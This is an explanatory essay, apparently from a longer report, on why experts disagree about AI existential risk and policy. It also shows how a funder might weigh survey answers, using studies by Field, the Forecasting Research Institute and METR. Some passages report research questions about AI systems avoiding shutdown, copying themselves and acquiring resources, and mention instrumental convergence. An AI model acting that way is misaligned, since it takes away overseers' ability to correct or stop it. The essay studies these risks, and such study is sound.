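| Beliefs about cause and effect | Whether a cap would push developers towards more efficient algorithms | Hold the forecasts fixed and ask what the cap would lead to, step by step |
| Values | Whether a slightly lower risk of catastrophe is worth more government power | Specify all the cap's effects and ask whether the result is better or worse |

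It makes sense to run the tests in roughly this order, because a misread question can look like any of the other disagreements.

Public debate provides some evidence on which causes are common. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points where each pair first diverged. On average, 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, leaving about 4% for definitions.

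One such pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligent AI. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

Values mattered more when the argument was about what governments should do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether the labour market would correct itself, but also about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help the people it hurts. This is only one pair, but it is a reason not to assume that disputes about AI policy have the same causes as disputes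 about AI risk.

Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments guests made on one podcast, which may not be the ones that convinced the guests themselves. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer more than 40% of the value judgements and could have missed others.

#### Tabulating the answers against a forecast

Suppose 40 experts say whether an American compute cap would help or harm and whether they expect China to adopt a matching cap within two years.

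| Expects China to follow? | Cap helps | No net effect | Cap harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (20 experts) | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| No (20 experts) | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| All 40 | 21 | 5 | 14 |

The bottom row shows experts divided over compute caps, and the rows above it suggest that they mostly disagree about whether China would follow. But experts who distrust regulation might be pessimistic about both China and the cap, in which case their forecast about China would not be the cause. To find out, the researcher can ask every expert whether the cap helps or harms if China follows, and again if it doesn't. If most of the 13 critics in the middle row switch to "helps" when China follows, the forecast is the cause, but if they still say "harms", the cause is something else.

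Knowing that a forecast is the cause of disagreement helps a funder decide what to do. It could support work on an agreement with China first, or support a cap only if there is such an agreement. Answers about misaligned AI at the 2026 summit similarly differed with when guests expected AGI, though the organisers did not report how guests would have answered if they had assumed a different date.

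It is best to choose the forecasts before looking at the answers. A researcher who tests ten unrelated forecasts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of finding at least one apparent cause by luck.

### Why 111 AI experts disagreed

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to find out why experts' estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part, about two thirds of them academics. Participants rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field had based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The table shows the average ratings for five of them.

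| Statement | Everyone | Standard deviation | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.98 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
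| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first two averages are close to the midpoint of 3, but many respondents were not neutral. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but the safety researchers' averages appear to come from only seven people, since each average is a multiple of one-seventh.

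The statement about safety work comes closest to a question about help or harm. Only 17% agreed with it, and the three groups gave similar ratings. So experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that safety work is not a waste of time. However, the statement combines two complaints, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth it would agree with only half of it.

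Field concluded that respondents fall into two broad camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees future AI as an agent with drives of its own. These beliefs correlated with preferences about when to build AGI. People who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8. A survey taken at one time can't show whether believing AI can be turned off leads people to want AGI soon, or the reverse.

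Field also suspected that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. (The abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21%, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about

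0.23² ≈ 5%

of the variation in their answers, and it may partly arise because worried people read more about safety.

An experiment within the survey tested this explanation more directly. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains much of the disagreement, because each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued into the last third of the survey, about 22 for each reading.

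### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute gave experts much more time in an *adversarial collaboration* it ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

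The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

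Their main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change was partly a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Some members of the two groups were also closer than the medians suggest. The most worried sceptic ended at 2%, much closer to the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%, than to the median sceptic.

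Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations often change their beliefs only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, although some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. Near-term forecasts explained little of the gap either. The best crux was whether an independent evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.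 But Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would respond to learning several such answers at once, so near-term forecasts taken together may explain more.

Longer-term forecasts differed much more. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in human well-being or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would cause harm and how extensive the harm would be.

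The two sides also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted demonstrations of dangerous AI instead of long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants reasoned from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Of the near-term questions, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

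#### What the risk estimates say about policy

Participants also estimated the risk assuming governments adopted certain policies by 2030. The median concerned participant put it at 9% if an enforced international agreement had paused AI research for at least six months, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated a figure of about 22% without such a pause. The sceptics' figures were 0.09% with the pause and 0.10% without it.

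Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants also considered what the policy's adoption would reveal about the world, so, as with the compute cap, these numbers don't isolate the policy's effect. The same is true of the numbers for a package of regulations that the organisers called "Muehlhauser policies", although all the concerned participants would be less worried if it were adopted by 2030.

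People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policymakers to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. If other sceptics agree, the two sides might support the same precautions even though their median estimates differ more than a hundredfold. The project did not settle whether they would also agree on which precautions help.

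### Ignorance or error

Persistent disagreement among informed people can be a sign that nobody knows the answer. One version of this argument rests on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, he proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs, all know one another's conclusions, and all know one another to be rational. If two experts still disagree after weeks of discussion, at least one of these conditions has failed. An outsider who can't tell which expert made the mistake has little reason to side with either.

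But the theorem doesn't imply that the evidence is evenly balanced. One side may have reasoned badly, or started from assumptions that a careful outsider would reject. Bostrom and colleagues note that the theorem's requirement of identical prior beliefs is especially doubtful in practice. The sceptics and concerned forecasters had very different starting points.

How uncertain a funder should be therefore depends on how far it trusts each side. Take the panel in which half the experts put the chance that a policy would help at 95% and half put it at 15%. A funder with equal trust in both halves arrives at 55%. If it has good reason to think the optimists are four times as likely to be right, it arrives at

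(0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 79%.

The experts haven't changed their answers, but the funder is much less uncertain about the sign.

What a funder can conclude from disagreement also depends on its cause. If experts read the question differently, the spread of their answers is not evidence of sign uncertainty. If they disagree about a forecast, the funder is as uncertain about the policy as it is about the forecast. If they agree on all of a policy's effects but value them differently, a funder that has settled its own values can know whether to count the policy as good or bad, even if the panel is evenly split.

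## How far expert answers count as evidence

A funder that can't tell which side has reasoned better may go with the majority. If 24 of 30 experts expect a compute cap to help and six expect it to do harm, how safe it is to side with the 24 depends on how often such experts are right and how many of their errors they share.

### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the two conditions of his theorem:

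- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- *Competence.* Every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above 50%.

If both conditions hold, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right in a very large one. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

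| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 31 | 87% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 31 voters, a typical vote splits about 19 to 12 in both columns. The majority is usually right in the first column and usually wrong in the second, so a funder can't tell from the vote which column applies.

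The theorem also requires a correct answer, so it may not apply to disputes that are purely about values.

### Why 30 experts can count as three

Experts who answer in private can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes but doesn't remove common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. A study that has misled one expert has probably misled others who read it. AI strategists also share reading lists, offices and conferences.

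Statisticians can express the cost as an *effective number* of experts. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an estimate whose error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the error in their average is

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*.

For *k* independent experts it would be *v* / *k*. Setting the two equal gives

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

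With 30 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1,

so their average is about as accurate as that of three independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 30 experts | Effective number, 300 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so inviting ten times as many people from the same group adds almost nothing. Inviting people from different groups helps more: if the 30 experts came from two groups of 15, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, the effective number would rise from 3.1 to 5.8. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured the correlation among AI strategists.

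Shared evidence also limits how reliable even a huge panel can be. Suppose the available evidence points the right way on 80% of policy questions, and each expert gets 70% of those right. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each expert gets only 20% right. Overall, each expert is right

(0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 60%

of the time. If their errors were independent, a panel of thousands would almost never be wrong. Because they share the evidence, the panel is right on about 80% of the questions however large it grows.

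So experts can be right more than half the time on policy questions overall but less than half the time on a particular kind. That kind may be overrepresented in disputes over whether a policy helps or harms, because researchers have little reason to run a survey when the evidence is clear.

### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

Finding out whether experts are right more often than not requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is the best-known researcher to do this for politics. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) cites his work among the evidence that simple models often do at least as well as political experts. Election forecasts can be checked this way because the winner is eventually known, but nobody will learn what would have happened without a compute cap.

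Academics have had some success predicting the results of a simple experiment. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied what they offered for good performance. They showed academic experts the results for three versions of the offer and asked them to predict the other 15. The average forecast of the 208 experts who answered had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts also improved accuracy considerably.

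DellaVigna and Pope found that forecasters with more citations, higher academic rank or experience working on the topic were no more accurate, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting how hard people would work, but just as good at ranking the offers by how much effort they produced. A funder choosing between goals mainly needs a ranking, and on this evidence it can't assume that the most senior respondents give the best one.

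These experts started with three results from the same task, and the offers differed by about a paragraph of instructions. An AI policy expert predicting the effects of a compute cap doesn't have results from three earlier caps to work from.

Forecasters did worse in a larger experiment. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reported a trial of dozens of four-week programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges, including behavioural scientists, failed to predict which programmes would work best. According to the Timmerman Report (2022), the researchers also found that the predictions were 9.1 times too optimistic.

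The evidence that the judges could not rank the programmes is weaker than it sounds. Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that each judge rated only three programmes, and that each programme received five predictions from practitioners and nine from public health academics. Most programmes also had too few participants for the trial to separate their effects from one another. With so few forecasts of such similar effects, the judges would probably have looked unskilled even if they had some skill.

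The overoptimism is better established and extends beyond gyms. Bowen reanalysed five sets of predictions by 640 behavioural scientists, including the sets from the gym trial and the key-pressing experiment. The table shows four of the comparisons.

| What the experts predicted | Average prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from an exercise programme | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
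| Rise in take-up from a "nudge", such as a reworded letter | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Fall in points scored when payment came two weeks late | 71 | 25 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding would replicate | 54% | 32% |

In the first three rows, the experts were right about the direction of the effect and wrong about its size. Their success on direction is only weak evidence that they can tell help from harm. Of the 53 exercise programmes, only one had an estimated effect below zero, and that result could have been due to chance. Someone who answered "helps" every time would have done as well as the experts.

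The last row comes closer to a test of the competence condition, because each study either replicated or didn't. The psychologists' probabilities scored worse than assigning 50% to every study would have, so a reader would have lost accuracy by taking them at face value. The psychologists may still have been right at least as often as they were wrong, because the scoring rule penalises confident mistakes heavily.

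Bowen concludes that behavioural scientists overestimate how well behavioural science works. If AI governance experts have the same bias, a survey will overstate the benefits of the measures they specialise in. Bowen also says in the forecasters' defence that their questions were probably harder than those experts usually face, because researchers run experiments on questions without obvious answers. Questions about contested AI policies are probably harder for the same reason.

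### When experts got the direction wrong

A trial of AI coding tools gives a clearer case of experts being wrong about the direction of an effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers were recruited to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

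Experts were asked to forecast how AI tools would affect programmers' speed in a trial. They received the details of the trial, and most could earn up to $50, and some up to $100, for an accurate forecast. On average, 34 economics experts predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers instead took 19% longer when they could use AI.

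Averaging the 88 forecasts should have removed most of the error if the forecasters had erred independently. The average was still nearly 60 percentage points off, so the forecasters must have shared most of the error. Both professions shared it, although a survey designer might have expected their different training to make their errors cancel out.

The programmers made the same mistake about their own work. They expected to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts may likewise learn little about the effects of AI policy from years of practice if nobody measures those effects.

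One trial with 16 programmers can't establish that AI tools slowed programmers down in general. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, estimated the slowdown at between 2% and 39%, and considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers" (METR, 2025).

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated in February that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The saving for 47 new recruits was 4%, with a range that also included a small slowdown. METR thinks both savings are probably underestimated, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

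The experts' forecast was therefore wrong for the tools of early 2025 but probably right about the direction a year later. An expert's prediction that export controls will slow Chinese AI could also be wrong in 2027 and right in 2030, or the reverse.

### Forecasts about existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the forecasts of people who study the dangers themselves. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions on topics ranging from AI test scores to human extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to have known answers.

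Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But on average, individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the trend will continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat the trend rule.

Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Subject knowledge seems to have helped, but not enough for most experts to expect what happened.

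Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. A funder that gave more weight to accurate forecasters, as in Cooke's method, would therefore still have no clear reason to side with those who are worried about that risk or those who aren't. The institute cautions that this reflects only the evidence so far, and more questions resolve in 2030.

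These forecasts covered a few years at most, and many concerned events unlikely from the start or quantities that change slowly. A compute cap would deliberately break the trend, so neither simple rule could predict its effects. The experts' record on trends doesn't show whether they could predict those effects.

### Judgements that nobody can score

Researchers can test a gym programme by withholding it from some members. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) write in *A guide to megastudies* that randomly assigning people to different messages or incentives is easier than randomly assigning them to different laws. They add that most such trials have followed people for only a month or two.

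The difficulty is worse for a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe, because experts can't learn from an outcome that both supporters and critics can explain. If governments adopt a compute cap in 2028 and humanity reaches 2100 safely, supporters will credit the cap, and critics will say the danger was never there. If a catastrophe happens, supporters can say the cap was too weak, and critics can say it drove development into less careful hands.

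Some parts of the question do get answers, such as how many chips smugglers bring past an export control or whether companies obey a reporting rule. An expert who answers those parts correctly has shown some understanding of how the policy works. That is a reason to think the expert is slightly more likely than not to be right about the final effect, though each step from compliance to safer development to lower risk adds a chance of error.

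These track records don't support assuming that experts are right 80% or 90% of the time about whether a disputed AI policy helps or harms. For policies that work through mechanisms the experts have studied, 55% to 60% seems a reasonable guess. When the answer depends mainly on how a rival government will react, a careful funder might assume 50%, in which case the share of experts on each side is no evidence either way.

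### Employers, funders and colleagues

Some experts have something to lose by giving a particular answer. An employee of an AI company may own shares that would fall if progress slowed. A researcher whose grants depend on concern about extinction benefits when people stay concerned. A specialist in compute governance who concluded that it does harm would have to find other work.

Such interests make an answer less informative when it fits them and more informative when it doesn't. Suppose company employees would call a compute cap harmful 90% of the time if it really was harmful, and 70% of the time if it would help. When an employee calls it harmful, the odds that it is harmful rise by a factor of only

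90 / 70 ≈ 1.3.

When an employee says that it would help, the odds that it would help rise by a factor of

30 / 10 = 3.

A survey can let readers make this adjustment by asking respondents who employs and funds them, and reporting the answers separately for each group.

Interests probably don't explain every forecasting error, however. Some of the machine learning experts who forecast the results of METR's trial worked at leading AI companies, but the economics experts, mostly academics and doctoral students, were just as wrong. In a trial of text messages promoting vaccination, which Collins also describes, the scientists who designed the messages couldn't predict which would do best, while members of the public did fairly well. But the scientists underestimated the messages' average benefit by about a quarter, which is hard to attribute to self-promotion.

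Excluding everyone with a stake in the answer would also exclude people with essential knowledge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Independent experts judging whether a slowdown would help therefore lack evidence that some company employees have seen.

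Deference to colleagues can distort a survey even when nobody has money at stake. Suppose ten of 30 respondents have thought a question through, and the other 20 all adopt the view of one respected person among the ten. That person's view now accounts for 21 of the 30 answers. If the ten thinkers' errors are independent, the effective number is

30² / (21² + 9 × 1²) = 2.

Asking only the ten would have given an effective number of 10. The 20 who deferred may have been sensible to do so, since the respected colleague probably knows more than they do, but their answers add nothing to that colleague's. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking for first impressions separately, as Cotra did, and by asking respondents whose opinion they relied on.

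### How quickly answers go out of date

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project abandoned forecasts less than three months old. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

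They had also changed their minds about when AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Even the author who expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for their update, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A survey that counted each of their answers as separate evidence of fast progress would mostly be counting METR's estimate several times.

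Experts' answers about policy can become outdated when the forecasts behind them change. If many guests at the 2026 summit have since moved their predicted dates for AGI forward, the February average for misaligned AI may no longer reflect their views, because their answers varied with those dates.

The technical assumptions behind expert answers also change quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) described a pilot in which people tried to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. If better AI helps developers get more from each chip, experts who supported a fixed limit on training compute in 2024 may now think such a limit much less useful.

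Some answers go out of date faster than others. An opinion about whether a government should hold more power over companies may last for decades, and one about how long it takes to set up a new regulator should last for years. Conditional answers also last longer than unconditional ones. "A cap would help if AGI is at least five years away" can remain true after the expert has stopped expecting AGI to be that far off. For answers that depend on the pace of AI, a researcher could ask the same people three or four of the main questions again every few months, instead of waiting years to repeat the whole survey.

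### Whether a survey is the wrong tool

One objection, made on the forum LessWrong, is that a survey is the wrong way to find out which intermediate goals are valuable. On this view, a strategist should start from the outcome that matters, such as humanity surviving advanced AI, and reason backwards to what would bring it about. They should also identify the main obstacles, look for faults in each idea, and find out what options exist. The aim is to discover goals and dangers that nobody has thought of, which averaging existing opinions can't do.

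Suppose the desired outcome is that no company releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Somebody has to test each model before its release, the tests have to detect the dangerous ability, and somebody needs the power to stop the release. Working out how to detect the ability might show that testers can't write good tests without classified information about pathogens. Getting security clearances for testers then becomes a goal, although it might never have appeared on a questionnaire.

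The objection is correct about finding new options. A survey that rates 53 goals doesn't measure how good a 54th would be, and a high score doesn't supply a missing argument for a goal. If a funder has one month of a good strategist's time and no clear list of options, the strategist should probably spend it thinking rather than surveying experts.

But careful reasoning also goes wrong, and the person doing it is badly placed to notice. If a plan depends on five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are is only

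0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A strategist attached to a plan may see every step as obvious. Thirty experts can each say in a few minutes which step they doubt most, and if 20 choose the same one, the strategist knows which step to re-examine. This works even if the experts are poor at judging the plan as a whole, because the strategist is relying on their reasons and can check them.

Surveys can also add to the list of options. Aird and Räuker's respondents, for example, proposed independent organisations to audit AI companies. Surveys can also stop one overconfident person from doing damage alone, which was the purpose of Cotra's 2023 poll. The objector also accepted that a survey can create common knowledge, where people learn what others think and know that others have learned it too. Someone who privately doubts a popular goal may speak up after seeing that a third of the field shares the doubt.

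METR (2026) takes a similar view of its own surveys on how much AI tools help people at work, calling surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It says their most severe problem is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, but that surveys are cheap and can address some questions that would otherwise be intractable. For AI policy, the other evidence would include case studies of past regulation, data on what companies do, and the backward reasoning the objector recommends.

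### How far to change one's mind

A funder can turn these considerations into a rough rule for updating its *prior*, which is how likely it thought a policy was to be beneficial before it saw the survey.

1. Work out the effective number of experts.
2. Multiply it by the share of respondents who expect benefit minus the share who expect harm. This gives the net number of independent votes.
3. Choose a probability *p* that an expert is right about questions of this kind. For each net vote, multiply the odds that the policy helps by *p* / (1 − *p*).

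In the example of the compute cap, 24 of 30 experts, or 80%, expect benefit and 20% expect harm. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 3.1, so the net vote is

3.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 1.9.

If each expert is right 60% of the time, each net vote multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The survey as a whole multiplies them by

1.5^1.9 ≈ 2.1.

A funder that began with a 50% probability that the cap would help should move to about 68%. One that began at 30% should move to about 48%, and would still think the cap slightly more likely to do harm. If the first funder treated the 30 answers as independent, it would count 18 net votes and move from 50% to more than 99.9%.

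The result depends heavily on the two guesses. The first funder would move to about 87% with a correlation of 0.1, but to 59% with a correlation of 0.3 and experts who are right only 55% of the time. The formula for the effective number strictly applies to averages of estimates, not votes, so a funder should try several values and see whether its decision changes.

Under the original assumptions, even a unanimous panel would bring the first funder's probability only to about 78%. The funder should update even less if it had talked to many of the same experts before forming its prior, because the prior would already reflect their opinions.
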